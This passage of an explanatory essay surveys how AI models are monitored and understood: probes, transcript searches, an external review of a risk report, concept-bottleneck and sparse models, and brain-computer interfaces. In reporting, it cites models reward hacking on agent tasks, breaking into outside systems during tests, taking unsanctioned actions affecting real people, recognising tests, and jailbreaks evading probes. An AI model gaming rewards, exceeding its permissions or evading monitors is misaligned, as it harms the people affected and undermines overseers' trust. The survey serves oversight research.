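The reviewer reads only about 1% of the actions. If it also forwards 90% of the harmful actions it reads and 1% of the others, people receive about 181 cases, of which 81 are harmful. But the system misses 19 harmful actions, including 10 that the reviewer never sees because the probe didn't flag them.

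Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed similar systems to catch users who misuse their models. A January instalment of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) compares them. Anthropic's probes use all of the model's layers and check the request and answer together for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer and check only the request, for cyberattacks. Anthropic's probes did well against people trying to defeat them, but existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

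Both systems look for dangerous users, and success at this doesn't show that probes can detect a misaligned model. Developers can write plenty of examples of harmful requests but have far fewer confirmed cases of a model pursuing its own aims.

In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers outside the large laboratories tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. They then used simple invented coding examples to find a direction associated with cheating. To check what it represented, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use.

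Goodfire reports that its probes work well on data they weren't trained on and catch cases that monitors of the written reasoning miss, which is the main thing an auditor would want from a second source of evidence. The reported rates of cheating need careful interpretation because they cover behaviour ranging from copying remembered solutions to merely reasoning about hidden tests. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results, but other researchers can download the models and try to reproduce the results, which they can't do with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

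Companies still find most past incidents by searching text. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), investigators scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet during a test, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four break-ins to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. White-box tools are more useful afterwards for working out why a model acted as it did. Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate these break-ins, as well as AISI's cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

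Outside investigators may not be able to use these tools, because probes and NLAs can only help if someone can run the model. Henry points out that METR could not send questions to the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. Its leading example is suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, which needed only a simple method.

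The team had learned this from its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 reducing their errors without knowing how small the errors had to be for an SAE to be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple, boring and actually work.

The team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and does not call it useless in the post. One critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and that researchers who demand results within ten years will miss the most important ones. Another commenter thought that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. Both could be right, but giving up on a complete account makes it harder to rule out hidden faults.

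Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better.

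Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this, but Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic had wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, which was less than a month away when Lindsey wrote. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, noting that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

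### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Someone other than the developer should judge whether all these methods together justify trusting its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

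In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

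The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For its March review of a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had received other materials besides the unredacted report. Deeper access might have raised or lowered the October reviewers' confidence in Anthropic's methods.

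If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review appeared. To cover that model, METR would have to make a new judgement, which would have to depend more on the safeguards, audits and monitors that METR had less confidence in.

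## Do models designed to be interpretable deserve more trust?

METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods concern networks that nobody designed to be interpretable. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use models simple enough to understand directly.

An explanation added to a black box afterwards is often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original on every input, it could replace the original. An imitation that matches in only 90% of cases misdescribes the original in the other 10%, and a defendant or patient may not know which group their case is in.

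The argument is strongest against explanations that use a second model to imitate the whole original. An explanation of a single output can be incomplete without being false, and researchers can test it by intervening on the model. But when people can read the original model, they don't need a second one that may not be faithful to it.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many developers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least as a general rule. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for

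- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

A public formula lets a defendant check whether the court has the right number of offences and lets a lawyer object to the use of age or sex, which they can't do if the formula is secret.

Rudin expects such models to exist for many problems because very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. The company Guide Labs draws a related lesson in its technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It cites research in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave contradictory explanations, with a feature counting in favour of a decision in one model and against it in another. Another training run could have produced a different mechanism, so an explanation of a black box may reveal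 little about the problem itself.

Readable models can also expose errors in the data. Researchers discovered the mistake about asthma and pneumonia because a rule-based model trained on the same records as the neural network contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death, which nobody could have read in the network's weights.

The main objection is that Rudin's best cases involve tables whose columns, such as age and number of offences, already mean something to people. A pixel means nothing on its own, and a short list of rules about pixels will not identify a tumour. Rudin's group has also built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, so her case isn't limited to tables, but nobody has found a short set of rules that can write a program.

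### Deciding from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, extend the approach to images. The network that scores the named concepts can be complex, but the second stage, which makes the decision, is often very simple. Suppose a model grades knee X-rays using three concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and reports arthritis if this total is above zero:

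total = (2 × narrowed joint) + (1.5 × bone spurs) + (1 × hardened bone) − 2

For one patient, the network gives scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1:

0.4 + 1.35 + 0.1 − 2 = −0.15

The model therefore reports no arthritis. A physician who looks at the X-ray and sees that the joint is clearly narrowed can change the first score to 1. The total becomes

2 + 1.35 + 0.1 − 2 = 1.45

and the model now reports arthritis. She has corrected the reason for the mistake as well as the answer. If she had changed only the score for hardened bone, from 0.1 to 0, the decision would have stayed the same.

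The physician can read how the scores lead to the decision, but not how the network arrived at the scores. She can, however, check the scores against the picture.

The scores may also carry information that their names don't describe, a fault called leakage. Suppose older patients are more likely to have arthritis for reasons that the three concepts don't cover. The network could learn to score bone spurs as 0.99 in older knees and 0.91 in younger ones. A physician would read both scores as "bone spurs present", but the difference adds 0.12 to the total for older patients, enough to decide a close case. If she replaces both scores with 1, she removes the information about age, so a correct change to a concept can make the decision less accurate.

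Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the second stage on the true labels, which mark bone spurs only as present or absent, so it never learned to use small differences between scores. However, the decision may be less accurate, because the second stage can't use anything the concepts leave out and wasn't trained on the network's imperfect predictions.

### What happened when people made the corrections

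In the original tests of concept bottleneck models, researchers automatically replaced wrong concept scores with the right ones, and the models' decisions became more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first studies in which people changed the scores while doing a task with such a model (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*).

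In one study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at 10 photographs and chose between melanoma, a skin cancer, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave its own diagnosis and scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could move a slider to change a score and watch the diagnosis update. Seven of them made 93 changes in total. These tended to make the scores more accurate, but only 14 altered the diagnosis. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

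Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often people agreed with the model, which is closer to measuring reliance. The model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. Experts agreed with it 82% of the time when they didn't use the sliders, but with its first diagnosis only 66% of the time when they did. Furby and colleagues conclude that people who made no changes trusted the model too much and that the sliders helped people calibrate their trust. But experts may have used the sliders when they already thought the diagnosis was wrong, which would produce the same difference.

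In the other study, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts included the dealer's first card and the total value of the player's cards. Some participants had a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time in testing. Others had one that did so only 81.3% of the time, because it had learned from cards with different designs for aces and sevens. The table shows how often participants chose the best move, leaving out groups that also saw heat maps.

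| What people had | With the accurate model | With the inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts and sliders, but made no changes | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts and sliders, and made changes | 83.8% | 84.3% |

People who saw the concepts did better than people who saw only a suggested move, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The sliders did not significantly improve results overall, and any benefit was limited to the inaccurate model. People in the last two rows chose whether to make changes, so the two groups may have differed in skill or interest.

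When blackjack players made changes, they agreed with the model's updated suggestion 83% of the time, up from 77% for its first suggestion. Their accuracy did not reliably rise, so Furby and colleagues warn that sliders can lead people to trust a model too much, especially if they lack the expertise to judge its advice. The warning is reasonable, but the rise in agreement is only about four moves out of 60. Players with the accurate model also rejected about a fifth of its suggestions, nearly all of which would have been right, so trusting it too little hurt their accuracy more than trusting it too much.

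Furby and colleagues think corrections had so little effect on decisions because people and models relied on different concepts. A dermatologist might correct the sign she considers most important, but the model may hardly use it. Leakage could also have contributed, but the researchers did not measure it. In either case, accurate and readable concepts were not enough to make the sliders useful.

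### Language models with most connections removed

No short list of concepts covers everything a language model might write about. OpenAI researchers tried to make the network's connections readable instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts.

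For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detected an opening mark, and another distinguished single from double marks. An attention head then carried the type of mark forward to the end of the text. The circuit had 12 parts and nine connections, and it could do the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model held at its average activations. Removing circuits like this one from the models badly damaged performance.

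The researchers ran a more impressive test using a circuit for closing nested lists. The model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that a long enough list would make the model treat a nested list as if it were not nested. This happened, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

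These are some of the clearest explanations of a language model's behaviour so far, but the models are tiny, and researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits seemed simple. Each took about a day to interpret, and the third was only partly readable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues conclude that it will not be feasible to train frontier models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says he regards the need to train a special model as a drawback, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. If Cammarata is right that ordinary networks are already largely readable, there is even less reason to train sparse ones.

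The sparse models could still help people understand ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained some of them alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important subject such as deception, but so far they have shown it only for simple features of code.

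### Readable circuits can still be wrong

Designing a model to be readable doesn't guarantee that an explanation of it is faithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits. He then used the same kind of search to look for a circuit that performed an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this task.

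Drori also studied sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. To find circuits, he used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could get these right by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second method. But many of the circuits did rely on it, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender.

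Drori blames the method of finding circuits, not sparse training itself. He also replaced removed parts with zeros, and he thinks that using averages, as OpenAI did, may give more faithful circuits. OpenAI's successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for its explanation of that circuit, but other small, tidy circuits need similar tests.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. If removing the weight raises the average prediction error by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They accepted a rule only if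 it accounted for at least 75% of the effect and applied to no more than half of the text.

In repeated tests on new text, the rules held for 15% and 9.6% of the remaining weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. One weight, for example, mattered at the Python keywords "import" and "from". Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights more readable. But the rules still failed for most of the remaining weights, perhaps partly because they could describe only simple patterns in nearby words. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

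### A concept bottleneck for eight billion parameters

Guide Labs took a different approach with a much larger model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. The model splits each activation into about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 concepts that it learned without names, and a remainder. Every part adds to or subtracts from the score of each possible token, so

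token score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

This sum is exact, which is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder's approximate reconstruction. When the model advised someone about putting all their savings into one stock, the largest contributions to one passage included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contributions to token scores. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of what determines the output people can read. For example, if named concepts contributed 1 unit, unnamed concepts 7 and the remainder 2, the figure would be 80%, but people could read only 10% of the total. The company also found that dropping the remainder would raise the figure to 100% by construction, without naming any more concepts.

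When a model's parts have no names, people can trace its decisions without understanding them. Liu (2025), in *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue*, describes a news classifier that records its decisions as chains of symbols, and hopes such records will make AI a trustworthy partner. For a headline about basketball, the record is "Symbol 227" twice in a row. An auditor could confirm which symbol the model used, but would still have to work out what it meant.

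One objection, from a post about *Steerling-8B*, is that training a model to match labelled concepts might make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. This can't be entirely right about the last step, where the concepts' contributions are part of the token scores. The objection is stronger for the billions of parameters before that step, which determine which concepts become active and are as opaque as in any other model.

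Guide Labs' own experiments also give some reason for caution. Late in the first stage of training, strengthening a concept inside the model did not reliably make it write about that concept, and about a third of less common concepts never became active. Extra training raised the method's score on a combined measure of relevance and writing quality from 1.02 to 1.15, out of a maximum of 2. But asking for the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before the extra training.

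Steerling-8B performs better than one might expect given these constraints. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, which are similar in size but used more computing power. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, adding the concepts had a small, fixed effect on how performance scaled, and Guide Labs' measures of interpretability improved. If this continued at larger scales, the loss of accuracy would matter much less than it does for sparse models. But Guide Labs has not trained a frontier model, and Steerling-8B solves only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions.

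### Jobs for readable models

Simple readable models are a good choice for decisions based on a modest number of meaningful facts, such as loan applications and some hospital risk scores. An organisation should at least try one before accepting a black box. Concept bottleneck models suit image tasks where experts agree on the relevant signs and have labelled enough examples. Before relying on one, a hospital should check for leakage and test whether its own physicians make better decisions with it.

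No interpretable-by-design model can handle a day of programming nearly as well as the systems that companies already use. A replacement would have to match those systems' ability to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over thousands of steps. Its concepts would also have to cover more than topics. Most of Steerling-8B's named concepts are topics, and only eight of its more than 33,000 labels concern alignment. If an agent built this way were about to delete a company's only backup, its concepts might show only that it was writing about databases and backups.

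A company could still use a readable model to control one dangerous step. An opaque agent could do the programming, while a few fixed rules allowed it to delete a database only if a recent backup existed, a test had successfully restored that backup, and a named person had approved the deletion. The rules should get these facts from the backup system and the approval records, because even a readable rule offers no protection if the agent can give it false information.

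## What could brain-computer interfaces add?

A rule that a named person must approve each deletion works only if that person is paying attention. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, and the agent's activations would not reveal this. A brain-computer interface (BCI) might reveal it, because it measures the person's brain activity.

Advocates of brain-computer interfaces hope they will let an AI adapt to signs that its human partner is overloaded or has stopped checking the AI's work. They also hope a faster connection could help people keep up with machines. Researchers might also match patterns of activity in brains with patterns in models and translate between them. Most of the evidence comes from work with other aims, such as restoring speech to people with paralysis.

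### Noticing that someone has stopped checking

A BCI for this purpose is passive, meaning that the person sends no commands. Instead, a computer analyzes signals that the brain produces anyway for signs of effort, doubt or inattention. The usual method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes in a cap.

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), Baker, Hinton and colleagues tried this with an AI assistant. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone and decided whether each object was a target. The assistant coloured a marker over each object, red if it judged the object a target and blue if not. In some blocks of trials it answered at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

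Operators' accuracy was 87.1% with the fast assistant and 90.3% with the slow one when the advice was right, but fell to 50.2% and 61.1% when it was wrong. The researchers then used a decoder to predict from each operator's EEG whether the object was a target. The decoder measured how the signals at 16 electrodes rose and fell together, and converted this into a prediction with much the same formula as a linear probe. On the trials with wrong advice, its accuracy was 70.1% with the fast assistant and 75.8% with the slow one. The researchers think visual areas of the brain can register what is there even when the person goes on to follow the AI.

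They also combined the operators into teams. When the fast assistant gave wrong advice, teams of eight were right 74.2% of the time using only the operators' answers and reaction times, and 81.8% of the time using the EEG as well. With the slow assistant, teams of eight reached 100% without the EEG, but adding the EEG raised the accuracy of teams of four from 85.9% to 92.8%.

The researchers simulated these teams by combining the 17 people's recorded answers in every possible way, including 24,310 teams of eight. This produced more than 11 million team decisions, but they all come from the same 17 people, and any two teams of eight share nearly four members on average. The design implies that each operator received only about 33 wrong cues from the fast assistant and 15 from the slow one. Because the two assistants differed in accuracy as well as speed, the study can't show that speed caused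 the difference in how people behaved.

The decoder's scores may also be inflated. For each operator, the software selected the part of the session and the range of reaction times in which targets and other objects were easiest to tell apart. This would inflate the scores if the selection used the same trials on which the decoder was later scored. The EEG recordings ended 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, apparently before the slow assistant had given any advice. That would explain why wrong advice did not corrupt the signal, but it would also contradict the researchers' proposal that the decoder was detecting a conflict with the advice.

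The benefit looks smaller when trials with correct AI advice are included. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), an earlier simulation by the same group, a majority vote of eight operators was right only 42.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 68.3% for their EEG alone. Over all trials in poor light, teams were right 93.3% of the time using EEG and the operators' stated confidence, and 91.1% using stated confidence alone. The second comparison matters more in practice, because nobody knows in advance when the AI will be wrong.

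A later study by some of the same researchers, *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (2026), used EEG to predict whether a person's decision was correct. In poor light, 23 people were right about 78% of the time. The decoder recognised 46.3% of their wrong decisions but also doubted 35.2% of their right ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, it would therefore flag about 104 of the 225 wrong ones and 273 of the 775 right ones. The chance that a flagged decision was wrong would be

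104 / (104 + 273) ≈ 28%

That is barely higher than the 22% for all decisions. Combining these weak signals still helped simulated teams of 16 when their votes were closely split, and the teams were right in 88.2% of those cases. Asking people how confident they were worked better, with teams right in 99.4%. In good light, where people made few mistakes, weighting votes by EEG led teams of eight to the wrong answer on about 90% of close votes.

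The researchers reply that people can state their confidence only after deciding, while the EEG is available earlier. But the decoder used signals up to a tenth of a second before each button press, so the time gained could be very short, and a live system would not have the timing of the press in advance.

Even an excellent brain decoder would show how much to rely on each operator, not how much to rely on the AI. It could help only when the operator's brain had registered something that the AI got wrong. If an AI agent hides a security flaw in code that the operator never reads, the operator's brain contains no evidence of the flaw.

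### A faster connection

Elon Musk, who founded the BCI company Neuralink, has long argued that people need a faster connection to machines. ITPro's *Elon Musk* reports his claim that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10. In 2024, Musk said that AI would get bored waiting for people to communicate, and compared the experience to "talking to a tree" (Fortune, 2024). Neuralink's long-term goal is a symbiosis of people and AI.

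This argument is about speed, and it is less clear how speed would make AI trustworthy. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav (2021) reported finding no satisfactory written case that BCIs would help align AI with human aims. Steven Byrnes replied in a comment that the best attempt he had seen was Tim Urban's 37,000-word blog post about Neuralink, but it had not convinced him.

The devices have improved quickly. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* described an implant that decoded a paralysed person's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of words wrong. The best evidence now comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex of a man paralysed by ALS. As he tries to speak, one network estimates which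 speech sounds he intends, and language models turn these into likely words. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues used implanted electrodes to decode sentences that people only imagined saying (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). Without surgery, Zhang, Levy and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere reconstructed what people were typing, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026).

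| Study | What people did | Vocabulary | Words decoded wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Tried to say set sentences aloud | 125,000 words | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues | Mouthed set sentences silently | 125,000 words | 3.5% |
| Kunz and colleagues | Imagined saying set sentences | 50 words | 14–33% |
| Kunz and colleagues | Imagined saying set sentences | 125,000 words | 26–54% |
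| Zhang and colleagues | Typed sentences in an MEG scanner | Open | 39% |

In formal tests, the error rate was below 1% at about 31 words a minute. In daily life the man averaged 56 words a minute, and he marked 53.3% of his sentences as completely right when they first appeared. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly right. These figures don't contradict the formal tests, because he judged strictly and often ran several sentences together, but they are a better guide to ordinary conversation.

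Error rates for small vocabularies can also mislead. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jones, 2026) shows that scores based only on the words a system supports can overstate how much of a person's intended speech it conveys. For example, a programmer couldn't say "database" with a 50-word decoder that lacked the word, even if the decoder identified all 50 words perfectly.

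Healthy people are unlikely to accept brain surgery to work with a chatbot, and the non-surgical method is still impractical. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that the MEG scanner fills a room and that the system produces text only after the person has finished typing. The system got 29% of characters wrong with MEG and 65% with EEG, which is cheaper and portable. People who can type also don't need a device that decodes their typing and gets 39% of the words wrong.

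An AI can make up for a poor signal by guessing what the person is trying to do. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* describes a 2025 experiment in which three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down used EEG to steer a cursor and a robotic arm. A second AI, the "copilot", used the decoded movements and a camera view of the scene to infer the goal and help complete the movement. All four participants were significantly faster with its help. The paralysed man moved four blocks with the arm in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not complete without the copilot. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports a 3.9-fold improvement in his cursor control.

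People did this live, unlike the drone teams. But Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* quotes the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández, who notes that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. The copilot also changes what success means, because if the man could not finish without it, the AI must have supplied part of what his brain signals left out. That works well with four blocks on a table, where there are few possible goals. Open-ended work has many, and a partner that completes half-expressed intentions there needs more trust.

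### 131,072 bits for one token

Musk's figure of 10 bits per second for people has some support. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister in which people processed information at around that rate in tasks from typing to memory. The measure counts only choices that affect the outcome, such as which keys a typist presses, but not how hard she presses them. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. English carries roughly one bit per letter, because context makes most letters easy to guess, so her rate is about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, the man with the speech implant communicates at a little under 5 bits per second.

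Suppose that each activation in one layer of a large model has 8,192 numbers, stored with 16 bits each. One token then produces

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 13,100 seconds, or more than three and a half hours, to take in one layer's activation for one token. A connection a thousand times faster would still need 13 seconds, and an agent processes many thousands of tokens in a working day, each with activations in dozens of layers.

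The comparison is rough, because the first figure measures storage and the second measures useful choices. Most of those 131,072 bits may not matter for any particular question. The model reduces its final activation to a choice of one token, which takes only 17 bits if the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens. Jiang notes that all the human estimates come from people acting through their bodies, so thought might run faster than behaviour. But nobody has measured this faster thought, and Jiang expects that beyond some point, more electrodes will bring diminishing gains because people still have to form and confirm what they want to express. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an advanced implant may be about as fast as making a phone call.

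Any connection would therefore have to select a small part of an activation and translate it into something the person can use. A natural language autoencoder already does this, although its descriptions include false details, and an implant would only deliver them sooner. The most valuable messages are also very short. For example, a warning that an agent is about to delete the only backup takes one bit, which a light on a screen can convey. The difficulty is detecting reliably when the agent is about to do so.

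A more ambitious reply is that people could learn to sense a model's state, such as its uncertainty, without words. Jiang cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the brain gave a person a sense of touch from a robotic arm and improved their control of it. Doing something similar with an AI's state is only an idea for now, and the signal would be harder to check. Engineers can test a pressure sensor with a known weight, but they rarely have a known answer against which to check a reading of what a model intends.

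### Matching brains with models

If brains and language models represent meaning in similar ways, a computer might translate between them directly. Researchers usually test for this similarity by predicting brain activity from a model's activations. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), seven people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. The researchers gave a language model the same stories. For each voxel, they found the weighted sum of the model's activations that best predicted the response, allowing for the few seconds blood flow takes to change. They fitted the weights on nine stories and tested the predictions on a tenth. The score is a correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones.

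*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports some high scores, with a best of 0.65 among models that read from left to right, as chatbots do, and 0.46 among models that read in both directions. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) takes the success of such predictions as evidence that models correspond at least partly to the brain's language network, though not one-to-one.

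However, a high score may have simple causes. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that some earlier studies had picked their test moments at random from the same recordings they used for fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, so a feature that encoded only which moments were close together in time beat the language models. A stricter test on one dataset showed that sentence length, sentence position and fixed word embeddings explained most of what trained models could predict. Context, which modern language models are good at using, added only a little.

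Supporters can point to experiments that change the similarity between language models and brain activity instead of just measuring it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained a version of BERT to match brain activity less closely, and its language skills were worse than those of a comparison model. A version tuned to match brain activity more closely did better. This suggests that the similarity is related to competence, although training a model to match brain activity less closely could also damage its abilities for other reasons.

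The match is much weaker for single units. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) paired each voxel in the language network with the one unit in a model that best tracked it. Across 12 models, the average correlation on new sentences was 0.065 in one experiment and 0.071 in another. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about half a percent of the variation. Randomly rotating the latent space, which preserves all distances but mixes the units together, lowered the scores to 0.054 and 0.052. The units are therefore not arbitrary, which gives some support to reading neurons individually. But the match is too weak to translate a model's state for a particular person.

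None of these studies sends anything from a model to a brain, so direct translation remains a concept. A map fitted to people's responses to stories can also cover only what the brain and the model have in common, whereas auditors most need help with what is peculiar to the model. Language models learn some things with no obvious human counterpart, such as when to start a new line and perhaps a tendency to exploit errors in a reward model. Even a perfect match in how two partners understand a sentence would not show that they had the same aims. Two people can understand an order to delete a backup in the same way, although one intends to carry it out and the other to prevent it.

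### Opaque decoders and private thoughts

A BCI adds another network that people have to trust. Card's decoder is a transformer, the same type of network as a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to interpret brain signals and used AI agents to improve the software. When such a decoder produces a fluent sentence, some of the fluency comes from patterns the language model learned from what people usually say. The model could therefore replace something unusual that a person meant to say with something more common.

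The man with the speech implant has a good defence against this because he knows what he meant to say and can correct the text. If a decoder indicates that someone wearing a passive EEG cap doubts her decision, she may be unable to tell whether it has detected a doubt she was unaware of or made a mistake. Jiang argues that decoded activity should count as a person's expression only when the person has selected and confirmed it. The brain can activate a word as one of several candidates, or prepare a movement and then cancel it.

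That distinction also matters for privacy. Kunz and colleagues found that imagined and attempted speech produce similar patterns in the motor cortex, though the patterns for imagined speech are weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined speech better than chance. When they asked two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. When participants thought freely about subjects such as a favourite film quotation, most of the output was gibberish. These implants can sometimes detect words that a person did not intend to share, but they cannot read minds in any general sense.

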